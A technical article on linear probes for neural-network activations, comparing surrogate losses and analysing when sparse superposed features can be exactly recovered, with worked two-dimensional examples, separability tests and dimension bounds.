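# Surrogate loss functions for linear probes and the exact recovery of active features

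## Linear probes, surrogate losses and what exact recovery means

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a vector x with d entries, called the layer's activation for that input. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from the activation whether the input has a particular property, such as being in French or asking for help with a cyberattack. The probe computes the score w·x + c, where w is a weight vector and c is an intercept, and classifies the property as present when the score exceeds a threshold.

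Researchers choose w and c from labelled examples. They want few errors or none, but they nearly always minimise a surrogate loss, a function of the score that is easier to minimise than the number of errors. Minimising this loss can produce a probe that makes errors even when an error-free probe exists.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what the middle layers of a network contribute, and found that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Later work probed for more specific properties. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for "black disc" against "white disc" were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per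 cent at the fourth layer. A probe may therefore perform poorly because the property was badly chosen rather than because the information is missing.

Probes also serve as monitors. Checking every request with a second language model can double the compute needed to answer it, whereas a probe adds only a little arithmetic because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. The simplest probe they compare averages w·x over the words of a prompt. They fit their probes' weights by minimising cross-entropy (the logistic loss), but use a different objective, a weighted combination of false alarms and misses, to choose the threshold on separate data and judge the result. The threshold matters a good deal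 in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

### The model x = Φz

A feature, for present purposes, is a property of the input that is either active (1) or inactive (0). Suppose there are m of them, and collect their values in a vector z of zeros and ones. Each feature i has a direction φ_i in the space of activations, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. If features 2 and 5 are active, x = φ2 + φ5. Putting the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ gives the compact form

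x = Φz.

Only a few properties apply to any one text, so the model allows at most k features to be active at once. A state is one such combination of active features together with the activation it produces.

The interesting case is m above d, more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. It seems to be the ordinary case. Sparse autoencoders are networks that decompose a model's activations into a large dictionary of directions, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined published dictionaries with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some of these must overlap. The overlap shows up in the score of a probe for feature i:

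w·x + c = (w·φ_i) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w·φ_j) z_j + c.

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, the part of the score that comes from other active features.

Interference depends on the angle between the probe's weight vector and the other features' directions, and the weight vector need not point along φ_i. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not orthogonal. A probe for "cat" can still be free of interference from "happy" if its weight vector is orthogonal to the "happy" direction. The paper distinguishes linear representation, which means that x = Φz, from linear accessibility, which means that linear probes can read the features back from x. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility.

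Interference can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to occur together were given overlapping directions, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The effect of interference therefore depends on which features occur together as well as on the geometry of Φ.

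The model is an idealisation. Lee and colleagues list features that do not fit it, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The restriction to zeros and ones also matters. If an active feature could take any positive value, however small, active states would come arbitrarily close to inactive ones, and Borobia and colleagues point out that no feature would then be separable with a positive margin, whatever the directions.

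### Right verdicts and right values

A probe achieves exact recovery of a feature when it correctly classifies the feature as active or inactive in every admissible state. A feature is separable when some weight vector and threshold achieve this. Value recovery also requires the score itself to equal the feature's value, 1 in every active state and 0 in every inactive one.

No set of linear probes can recover the values of all m features when m exceeds d. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the m weight vectors and c the vector of intercepts, and suppose that WΦz + c = z in every state with at most k active features, where k is at least 1.

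- In the empty state z = 0, so c = 0.
- In the state where only feature i is active, the equation makes the i-th column of WΦ equal to the i-th unit vector.
- This holds for every i, so WΦ is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m.
- But Φ has only d rows, so WΦ has rank at most d, and d is below m.

The contradiction arises from states with a single active feature, so making features rarer does not remove it. Borobia and colleagues also give a lower bound on the interference for m features in d dimensions. If each probe is scaled so that its own feature adds exactly 1 to its score, the squared interference from one other feature, averaged over all pairs, is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this bound is about 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical interference of 0.03 from each active feature. A threshold can often remove interference this small.

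Three unit vectors in the plane (m = 3, d = 2), at 120 degrees to one another, show the difference between identifying active features and recovering their values. Any two of the directions have inner product −1/2, and each direction serves as its own probe. An active feature scores 1 when it is alone and 1/2 when one other is active. An inactive feature scores 0 when no features are active, −1/2 when one other is active and −1 when both others are. A threshold at 1/4 correctly classifies all three features in every state with at most two active, although most of the scores differ from the feature values. When all three are active, the directions sum to zero, which is also the activation of the empty state, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. No decoder can therefore distinguish these two states.

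Getting every verdict right is a weaker requirement than recovering the feature's value closely. If a score is always within less than 1/2 of the feature's value, a threshold at 1/2 gives every verdict correctly. The converse also holds if the probe has an intercept. Any score that is positive in the active states and negative in the inactive ones can be multiplied by a small enough positive number and shifted up by 1/2, which leaves it on the correct side of 1/2 with an error just under 1/2. Exact recovery is therefore equivalent to value recovery with every error below 1/2. This equivalence doesn't determine how many dimensions are needed, but Garg and colleagues show that m can still be far larger than d when k is small.

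### A running example in two dimensions

One small case is enough to show what the different losses do. It has three features in two dimensions, with directions φ1 = (1, 0), φ2 = (10, 0) and φ3 = (0, 1). Five states occur:

| Active features | Probability | Activation x | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | (0, 0) | inactive |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 1) | inactive |
| 1 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | active |
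| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | (1, 1) | active |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | (11, 1) | active |

The target is feature 1, which is active with probability 0.5. Feature 2 never occurs without the other two, just as a specific property entails more general ones. For example, a text that discusses Victor Hugo also mentions a writer and concerns France. The direction vector of feature 2 is parallel to that of feature 1 and ten times as long.

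The rule "first coordinate above 1/2" recovers feature 1 exactly, because both inactive states have first coordinate 0 and the three active ones have 1, 1 and 11. The margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest state, is 1/2. No line has a larger margin, because the inactive state (0, 0) and the active state (1, 0) are only 1 apart. The rule "first coordinate above 6" separates feature 2, and "second coordinate above 1/2" separates feature 3.

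A linear score can recover the value of feature 3 in all five states, but no linear score does so for feature 1 or feature 2. The second coordinate equals the value of feature 3, so it can serve as the score. For feature 1, the score must be 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). Only the first coordinate meets these conditions, and it is 11 in the last state, where the feature's value is 1. For feature 2, the score must be 0 at all three of these points, so it is 0 everywhere, including the one state in which the feature is active.

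Whether a feature is linearly separable depends on which states are admissible as well as on the feature directions. Suppose the directions stayed the same but feature 2 could also occur alone, with activation (10, 0). Feature 1 is inactive at (0, 0) and (10, 0) but active at (1, 0), which lies on the segment between them. A linear score cannot exceed a threshold at a point inside a segment and stay below it at both ends, so feature 1 would no longer be separable.

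### Every state, most states, all features

Exact recovery is a worst-case requirement, so a probe must be correct in every state with nonzero probability in the table, however unlikely. A probe that is wrong only when feature 1 is active alone has an error rate of 0.1, but it still fails exact recovery. Borobia and colleagues therefore distinguish exact recovery from the probability that thresholded scores return the whole set of active features when s of them are active. They add that their limits on separability are worst cases and do not describe what fails in typical use.

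A probe can have a very low error rate even when it cannot recover a feature in every state. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1, each active independently with probability p. The activation is z1 − z2, which is 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are, so no probe recovers feature 1 in every state. But a probe that predicts feature 1 is active whenever the activation is above 1/2 is wrong only when both features are active. This happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01.

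The same activation looks poor when judged by how well it recovers values. The usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect value recovery and 0 for a constant guess. The best linear score for feature 1 has an R² of 1/2 for every p. Yet a threshold on the same score correctly classifies feature 1 as active or inactive 9,999 times in 10,000, so R² alone would wrongly suggest that half the feature is lost.

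In the worst-case sense, exact recovery requires every feature's probe to be right in every state, so recovering each of the m features separately also means recovering all of them at once. This doesn't hold when recovery is measured by average error. If each of 10,000 probes is wrong on one input in 10,000, there is an average of one wrong prediction per input, and the complete list of active features will often be wrong.

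### Why researchers minimise a substitute

The label y is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not. The score is s = w·x + c, with the intercept c shifted so that the threshold is 0. The product u = ys is positive when the probe's prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is 1 if u ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The average of this loss over the states is the error rate.

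The running example shows why this average is difficult to minimise. Suppose the rule is "first coordinate above t". For t below 0, the rule labels every state active and the error rate is 0.5. From 0 up to 1 the error rate is 0. From 1 up to 11 the rule misses two active states and the error rate is 0.3, and from 11 onwards it is 0.5 again. Gradient descent improves a probe by following the slope of the objective, but the error rate is flat between jumps, so there is no slope to follow. The error rate is also not convex. Between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Here the error rates at t = 0.5 and t = 10 are 0 and 0.3, which puts the line at 0.15 halfway between them, at t = 5.25, but the error rate there is 0.3.

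With many dimensions, minimising the 0-1 loss is hard in principle. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for linear rules, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The overview *Supervised Classification* (2017) adds that accepting an approximate solution does not necessarily help. The problem is hard in this sense when some errors are unavoidable. When the feature is separable, linear programming can find a separating rule from a list of the states. A researcher with a sample of noisy activations seldom knows in advance which case applies, and standard practice is to minimise a surrogate loss in both.

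A surrogate loss replaces the step with a convex function of u. Since u is linear in w and c, the surrogate risk, which is the average loss over the states, is then convex in the weights. Four surrogates are in common use for probes:

| Loss | Formula | Confident and right (u = 3) | At the boundary (u = 0) | Confident and wrong (u = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if u ≤ 0, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
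| Squared | (1 − u)² | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − u)² | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The squared loss (1 − ys)² is the ordinary least-squares error, since it equals (y − s)² when y is +1 or −1. Some researchers code the target as 0 or 1 and put the threshold at 1/2, which divides the loss by four and does not change any classification.

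In the squared-loss row, a score of 3 on the correct side has a loss of 4, the same as an incorrect score of −1, because squared loss measures distance from the target value rather than from the boundary. The other surrogates never increase as a correct score grows.

The losses differ more in how strongly each state affects the weights, which depends on the slope of the loss. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares these slopes in a related problem, where the score must rank an active example above an inactive one. The logistic slope levels off for very bad errors, so they all affect the weights about equally. The hinge slope is the same for every violation, whatever its size, and zero for u above 1. The squared hinge slope grows in proportion to the violation and is zero for easy cases. The slope of the squared loss grows in the same way, but this loss also keeps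 changing the weights for cases that are already right.

Some surrogates were also introduced for convenience. The hinge has a corner at u = 1, and *Learning with Smooth Hinge Losses* (2021) describes the squared hinge as an attempt to remove that corner. According to the paper, this produced a new model because the squared hinge does not approximate the hinge. The choice of surrogate sometimes makes little difference. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on estimating distributions, estimators built on these four surrogates and two others performed about equally well.

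The boundary column determines what a small surrogate risk guarantees about errors. The squared, hinge and squared-hinge losses are at least 1 wherever the verdict is wrong, so their average is never below the error rate. The logistic loss can be as low as 0.69 there, but *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) takes the logarithm to base 2, which raises the boundary value to exactly 1. In the running example, the rarest state has probability 0.1, so a single wrong state adds at least 0.1 to the average hinge loss. Any probe whose average hinge loss is below 0.1 therefore makes no errors.

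The converse of this guarantee is false, because a probe can classify every state correctly and still have a large surrogate loss. The score 2x₁ − 1, where x₁ is the first coordinate, gives the same classifications as the exact rule, with u = 1 in the first four states and u = 21 in the last. Its average hinge loss is 0, which is enough to show that it classifies every state correctly. Its average squared loss is 0.2 × 20² = 80, all of it from the last state, even though the probe classifies that state correctly. A probe that outputs 0 for every input, and so distinguishes nothing, has an average squared loss of 1.

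## When an exact linear readout exists

A linear probe for a feature is exact if its weight vector and threshold classify the feature correctly in every state. Whether an exact probe exists depends only on where the states lie. If none exists, a probe trained with any surrogate loss will make errors, and those errors are not evidence against the loss.

### Two hulls that must not meet

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A feature is separable exactly when the convex hulls of its active and inactive states do not intersect.

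No linear probe can separate the active states from the inactive ones if their convex hulls intersect. The score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. So if every active state scores above the threshold and every inactive state below it, the same is true of all points in their respective hulls. A point in both hulls would then have to score both above and below the threshold, which is impossible.

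Suppose instead that the hulls do not meet. Because there are finitely many states, we can choose a point p in the active hull and a point q in the inactive hull that are as close together as possible. The hyperplane that bisects the segment from p to q at right angles then separates the hulls. The active hull lies entirely on p's side, no nearer to the hyperplane than p. If an active state were nearer or on the other side, moving slightly from p towards it would give a point in the active hull closer to q, contradicting the choice of p and q. By the same argument, the inactive hull lies entirely on q's side, no nearer to the hyperplane than q.

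This construction also gives the largest margin, which is half the distance between the hulls. Borobia and colleagues interpret the margin as a tolerance to noise, because the readout still classifies every activation correctly after any disturbance shorter than the margin.

In the running example, the active hull for feature 1 is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (11, 1), and the inactive hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). They are 1 apart, which gives the margin of 1/2 found earlier. Feature 2 is active only at (11, 1), and its inactive hull is the unit square. They are 10 apart, so the margin is 5.

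### Testing separability with a linear programme

A linear programme optimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers handle very large ones. Given a list of the states, the test looks for w and c with w·x + c ≥ 1 in every active state and w·x + c ≤ −1 in every inactive one. The value 1 is arbitrary, because any separating score can be shifted and scaled up until it meets these conditions. For feature 1 in the running example, with w = (w₁, w₂), the conditions are

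- c ≤ −1 and w₂ + c ≤ −1 for the two inactive states;
- w₁ + c ≥ 1, w₁ + w₂ + c ≥ 1 and 11w₁ + w₂ + c ≥ 1 for the three active ones.

The choice w = (2, 0), c = −1 satisfies all five.

If feature 2 can also occur alone, it adds the inactive state (10, 0) and the condition 10w₁ + c ≤ −1. Adding 0.9 times the condition c ≤ −1 to 0.1 times the new condition gives w₁ + c ≤ −1, which contradicts w₁ + c ≥ 1. The same weights show that the active state (1, 0) lies in the convex hull of the inactive states, since (1, 0) = 0.9 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (10, 0).

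A negative result therefore comes with a proof that anyone can check without trusting the solver. Borobia and colleagues show that such a proof never needs more than d + 2 states. It usually has to average the activations of several states on each side before the two averages coincide, so they warn against picturing it as one active and one inactive state with the same activation.

Listing the states is seldom possible. With 1,000 features and at most five active there are more than eight trillion of them.

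### The collision frontier

Borobia and colleagues avoid the list by assuming that every combination of at most k features can occur. The weighted averages of these combinations then have a simple description. Each feature gets a level between 0 and 1, and the levels add up to at most k. The two hulls for feature i meet when

φ_i + Σ u_j φ_j = Σ v_j φ_j,

where the sums run over the other features and all levels u_j and v_j lie between 0 and 1. The left side is an average of active states, so 1 + Σ u_j must be at most k. The right side is an average of inactive states, so Σ v_j must be at most k. Moving the u terms across gives φ_i = Σ (v_j − u_j) φ_j, so a collision is a way of imitating φ_i with the other directions.

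The collision frontier κ_i is the smallest k, not necessarily a whole number, for which an imitation fits these limits. Feature i is separable with up to k active features exactly when κ_i is greater than k. For example, if κ_i is 7.4, the feature is separable with up to seven active features but not with up to eight. If no imitation fits, κ_i is infinite and the feature is separable however many others are active. Once k reaches the smallest κ_i in a code, at least one feature cannot be recovered by any affine rule, meaning any weight vector with any threshold. Solving one linear programme per feature, with d equations and 2(m − 1) + 1 unknowns, determines whether that feature is separable for every k.

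For three unit vectors at 120 degrees, the only imitation of φ1 is −φ2 − φ3, which requires u₂ = u₃ = 1, so κ₁ = 3. Each feature is separable when two features are active but not when three are, which is consistent with the threshold of 1/4.

In the running example φ1 = 0.1 φ2, so κ₁ = 1 and feature 1 would not be separable even if only one feature were active at a time. But it is separable in the five states that occur, because feature 2 is never active without feature 1. The frontier takes into account combinations of features that may never occur in real text, so a feature with a low frontier value may still be readable on the inputs a model receives.

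A code can also have as little average interference as its dimensions allow and still fail. For example, if each of d perpendicular unit vectors represents two features, then m = 2d and the average squared interference equals the lower bound (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). But every κ_i is 1, and the two features that share a vector produce identical activations when either is active alone.

The frontier depends on the code. Borobia and colleagues solved the programme for every feature of random codes with twice as many features as dimensions. The worst feature's frontier was about 3.2 in 50 dimensions, 4.4 in 100, 6.2 in 200 and 8.9 in 400, growing roughly as the square root of d. Small networks trained on a toy task with a fourth-power loss had somewhat higher frontiers of 4.5, 6.0, 8.0 and 10.5 in the same dimensions. Networks trained with squared error fell to about 1, because some features received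 very short directions, as φ1 is short beside φ2 in the running example. In any code where m exceeds d + 1, at least one feature cannot be read out exactly by a linear probe when more than about d/2 features can be active together.

**Features of varying strength.** Suppose an active feature can have any strength between α and 1, instead of always being fully on. Varying the strength of the non-target features does not affect separability, because averages of their present and absent states already cover every strength in between. A weak target, however, can prevent separation. In the 120-degree code with α = 1/2, consider two states in which feature 1 is active at half strength, one with feature 2 at full strength and the other with feature 3 at full strength. Their average is ½φ1 + ½(φ2 + φ3) = 0, which is the activation of the empty state, so feature 1 is now separable only when it occurs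 alone.

The frontier is therefore a worst case, which depends on the weakest strength that can occur and not on how often it occurs.

### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 matrices from released models. Twenty-four are decoders of sparse autoencoders, and the other sixteen are the weight matrices that project the feed-forward (MLP) blocks of the language model LFM2.5-350M back down to the model's width. The paper describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders in one passage, but separates the two groups in the abstract and the description of the experiment.

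For these matrices they used a sufficient condition for failure, rather than solving linear programmes. The condition is based on leverage, a least-squares measure that is low when the other directions can rebuild a feature's direction with small coefficients. Small coefficients make the feature easier to imitate, so low leverage limits how high the frontier can be. They compared each matrix with a random code of the same shape. In all 40 matrices, the condition guaranteed the loss of some feature at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random code. The guaranteed failures in the released matrices began at 13 to 45 active features.

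The paper concludes that a random code is "still safe" at levels where a released dictionary has already lost a feature. The test cannot establish this, because it gives only an upper limit on each frontier, and a random code may fail well below its limit. In one of the paper's small networks, the condition first guaranteed failure at 11 active features, but the measured frontier was 4. The condition also rules out nearly every feature of the random codes at the numbers of active features for which the dictionaries were built.

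The measurement establishes that each of the 40 matrices has a feature that no linear probe recovers in every combination of some 13 to 45 features, depending on the matrix. This result assumes that each column is a feature that can combine freely with any other. Some columns of a sparse autoencoder may never be active on real data, but the calculation still includes them.

### How many dimensions are enough

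The frontier describes one given code, whereas Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions the best possible code needs if linear probes are to recover all m features in every state with at most k active. They show that about k² log m dimensions suffice and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

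A nonlinear decoder needs far fewer dimensions than a linear readout. Classical results in compressed sensing show that about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice if the decoder can choose, from all the feature values that would produce the activation, those with the smallest sum of absolute values. The quadratic dependence on k comes from reading each feature with a single weight vector.

**Why k² log m dimensions suffice.** If each of the m directions has d entries, each chosen at random to be +1/√d or −1/√d, then every direction has length 1. The inner product of two directions is an average of d random signs, and its size reaches μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so when d is above 4 ln m/μ², some choice of signs makes every inner product smaller than μ in size.

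Suppose μ = 1/(2k) and each feature's own direction is its probe. With up to k active features, an inactive feature scores less than 1/2. An active feature contributes 1 to its own score, and the other active features, at most k − 1 of them, lower this by less than 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 therefore classifies every feature correctly, and the condition on the number of dimensions becomes d > 16k² ln m.

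**Why nearly as many are necessary.** A probe need not point along its own feature's direction, so showing that some directions must overlap is not enough. Garg and colleagues build codes in which all the directions are nearly parallel and linear probes still recover every feature. Each direction contains the same large component, and each probe is almost perpendicular to it. The proof therefore uses the numbers w_i·φ_j, which measure how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j. These numbers form an m × m matrix, with each probe scaled so that its response to its own feature is 1.

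1. This matrix has rank at most d. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must exceed about 1/k in size.
2. A single large entry does too little damage, so the argument applies the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. Each group must contain an interfering pair.
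3. Draw a graph that joins every interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, implies that a graph with a pair in every such group has many edges. There are enough of them for one probe to respond strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these 2k responses have the same sign. A state in which those k features are active and feature i is not gives the probe for feature i an interference of more than k × 1/k = 1.

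If the score must lie within ε of the feature's value, replacing 1/k with ε/k in step 4 gives an interference above ε, which completes the contradiction.

A bound for scores without an intercept does not cover probes with a threshold, because a probe with an intercept of 1/2 can keep every error just below 1/2 while its response to its own feature is tiny. Theorem 12 of Garg and colleagues handles this case by rescaling the probe so that its response to its own feature is 1. Let t be the threshold after rescaling. The empty state scores 0 and must count as inactive, so t is at least 0. The state with only feature i active scores 1 and must count as active, so t is below 1.

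If the k strong responses are positive, the state in step 4 scores above 1 and the probe gives a false positive. The printed proof includes only this case. If the responses are negative, the score falls below 0 when feature i is active together with k − 1 of the interfering features, so the probe misses feature i. This case uses a cutoff of 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k, which changes only the constants. No threshold between 0 and 1 avoids both errors. Applying an increasing function to the score, such as a ReLU, does not help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

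### Guarantees for most inputs

This proof uses unusual states, in which k features all push one probe in the same direction. Shi and colleagues observe that apparently conflicting bounds often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error. For linear probes, the bound depends heavily on whether the guarantee must cover every state or only most states.

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d. If k such terms all have the same sign, the interference is about k/√d, and keeping it below 1/2 takes roughly a constant multiple of k² dimensions. If the signs are random, the terms largely cancel, leaving interference of about √(k/d), so a constant multiple of k dimensions is enough for one probe. Keeping all m probes correct at once takes a further factor of log m.

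Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove guarantees of both kinds. They consider only probes that apply a threshold to the inner product with a feature's own direction, so their limits do not apply to every linear probe. For such a probe, the worst state in which the feature is inactive contains the k other features with the largest positive inner products with that direction. The worst state in which it is active contains the k − 1 others with the most negative ones. A threshold that separates the two cases exists exactly when the absolute values of all these inner products sum to less than the squared length of the direction. Unlike the linear programme, this test needs only sorting and addition.

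One code in the paper places 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions so that every inner product is +1/7 or −1/7. With at most three active features, an inactive feature scores at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. With four, an inactive feature can score 4/7, and an active one can score 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to separate active from inactive features in every state only when at most three are active. It can still work in some states with more, and the paper shows one with six active features in which a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly those six.

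When the feature directions form an equiangular tight frame and m is much larger than d, linear probes recover up to about √d/2 active features in the worst case. For directions with random Gaussian entries, the worst-case guarantee is of order √(d/log m). Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if each feature is active independently with the same small probability, the probes recover the whole set of active features with high probability when at most order d/log m features are active on average. This result requires directions that are spread evenly over the dimensions and have only small inner products with each other.

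In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixes one combination of k features and draws the directions at random. About k log m dimensions are then enough to bring every score close to its feature's value with high probability. In simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 24 active features, each with 40,000 trials, the failure rates predicted by a Gaussian version of the calculation approached the observed rates as failures became rare.

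The three results differ in their quantifiers. The bound of Garg and colleagues requires one code and one set of probes to be right for every state. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix the code and require correctness only for most states. Vompa fixes the combination and proves that most random codes handle it, though different codes may fail on different combinations. By averaging, however, at least one code must handle most combinations. For example, if each combination fails in at most 1 per cent of codes, some code fails on at most 1 per cent of combinations.

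### One case with numbers

The example has m = 1,000,000 features, of which at most k = 10 are active. The table uses natural logarithms, a value tolerance of 1/2 and no noise.

| Guarantee | Formula without constants | Dimensions by that formula | Dimensions with the proof's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, every state, sufficient | k² ln m | 1,382 | 22,105 |
| Linear probes, every state, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 500 | not specified |
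| Nonlinear decoder, every state, sufficient | k ln(m/k) | 115 | not specified |
| Linear probes, one fixed combination, 99 per cent of random codes | k ln m | 138 | 1,529 |

The first row omits the factor of 16 in 16k² ln m. The last row omits the factor of 8 and the allowance for failure in 8k ln(2m/δ), where δ = 0.01 is the permitted probability of failure. The other two rows come from theorems with unspecified constants, so the figure of 500 does not prove that 400 dimensions are too few.

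These constants can determine whether a bound is useful. With 10,000 features instead of a million, 16k² ln m is about 14,700, which is more than one dimension per feature. One dimension per feature is already enough to avoid interference.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem for random states has the same leading term, 8k ln(2m/δ), plus a correction for the largest inner product. This correction raises the requirement here to about 2,900 dimensions, even if the directions overlap as little as possible.

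The fixed-combination bound also shows where the second factor of k comes from. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features from a million. One code can handle all these combinations if each fails with probability below 1 in 3 × 10⁵³. Setting δ to this probability in 8k ln(2m/δ) adds a term of about 8k² ln(m/k) and gives roughly 11,000 dimensions. This is half the 22,105 in the first row, so part of that figure is due to looseness in the proof.

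The smaller figures hold only if the code is unrelated to the combinations it has to handle, and trained networks may not meet this condition. When words that tend to occur together have overlapping directions, as in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, the interference between them does not have random signs. Vompa points out that a decoder given a phrase such as "Christmas in July" must then recover "Christmas" without "December", the word it usually occurs with.

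## Squared loss and the ridge penalty

Of the four common surrogates, only squared loss gives an explicit formula for the optimal weights. The formula makes it possible to work out when a fitted probe misses an exact readout that exists. Researchers usually add the penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the weights small, which turns the method into ridge regression. With the feature's value z_i (0 or 1) as the target and 1/2 as the natural threshold, the objective is

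E[(w·x + c − z_i)²] + λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over states, each counted according to its probability.

The penalty does not apply to the intercept, so c can take its best value for any given w. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[z_i] − w·E[x], which makes the average score equal to the feature's frequency. Substituting this value turns the objective into

wᵀCov(x)w − 2w·Cov(x, z_i) + Var(z_i) + λ‖w‖².

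Here Cov(x) is the d × d matrix of covariances between the entries of the activation, and Cov(x, z_i) lists the covariance of each entry with the feature. The gradient with respect to w is zero when

w = (Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹Cov(x, z_i).

A positive λ guarantees that the inverse exists. With λ = 0 it exists if the activations vary in every direction.

The formula depends on the states only through their means, variances and covariances. Borobia and colleagues similarly prove that every linear readout has the same reconstruction error on two distributions of states with the same second moments (the averages of the products z_i z_j). Separability depends on which states occur, which these averages don't determine.

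### Scores that are right by too much

In the running example, the first coordinate has variance 18.25, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 1.15. Their covariances with feature 1 are 1.25 and 0.15. With no penalty, the optimal weights solve

- 18.25w₁ + 1.15w₂ = 1.25
- 1.15w₁ + 0.25w₂ = 0.15

The solution is w ≈ (0.043, 0.401), with c ≈ 0.191. The inactive state (0, 1) scores 0.593 and the active state (1, 0) scores 0.235. At a threshold of 1/2 the probe gets both wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent. Because the inactive state scores higher than the active one, no threshold classifies both correctly. The best threshold gets one of them right, which leaves an error rate of 10 per cent.

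An exact probe exists, but its squared loss is higher than the minimum. A weight vector separates the states of feature 1 when w₁ is larger than the absolute value of w₂, that is, when it points within 45 degrees of the first axis. Every such probe has a mean squared error of at least 0.156. The optimal probe has an error of 0.136, and its weight vector points 84 degrees from the first axis.

The state (11, 1) causes this. If a probe that uses only the first coordinate gives the active states (1, 0) and (1, 1) scores near 1, it gives (11, 1) a score near 11, where the squared loss is about 100. The best such probe has a nearly flat score, with 0.33 for the inactive states, 0.40 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 1.08 for (11, 1). The second coordinate equals the value of feature 1 on 80 per cent of inputs and never exceeds 1, so putting most of the weight on it gives a lower loss.

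Changing the length of φ2 isolates the effect. If φ2 = (a, 0), the last state is (1 + a, 1), and feature 1 is separable with the same margin of 1/2 for every a ≥ 0. But the unpenalised weights are proportional to (0.04 + 0.01a, 0.014a² − 0.01a), so the second weight exceeds the first once a is greater than about 2.55. Beyond this length the fitted probe is no longer exact, even though making φ2 longer only moves an active state further from the boundary, on the correct side.

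### The direction of linear discriminant analysis

Minimizing squared loss gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart. This is the direction in which the group means differ most, relative to the spread within the groups.

Let δ be the mean activation when the feature is active minus the mean when it is inactive. Let S be the average of the covariance matrices within the two groups, in proportion to their frequency, and let π be the probability that the feature is active. Then

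Cov(x) = S + π(1 − π)δδᵀ and Cov(x, z_i) = π(1 − π)δ.

Putting these into the ridge equation and moving the δδᵀ term to the right gives

(S + λI)w = π(1 − π)(1 − δ·w)δ.

The coefficient of δ on the right is positive, because 1 − δ·w equals 1/(1 + π(1 − π)δᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹δ). So w points in the direction of (S + λI)⁻¹δ, which is the discriminant direction when λ = 0.

In the running example, the group means differ by 5 in the first coordinate and by 0.6 in the second, and the standard deviations within the groups are about 3.5 and 0.4. Relative to the standard deviation, the difference is 1.44 in the first coordinate and 1.5 in the second, so the second is slightly better by this measure. The measure does not reflect that all the spread in the first coordinate comes from active states and lies on the correct side of the boundary.

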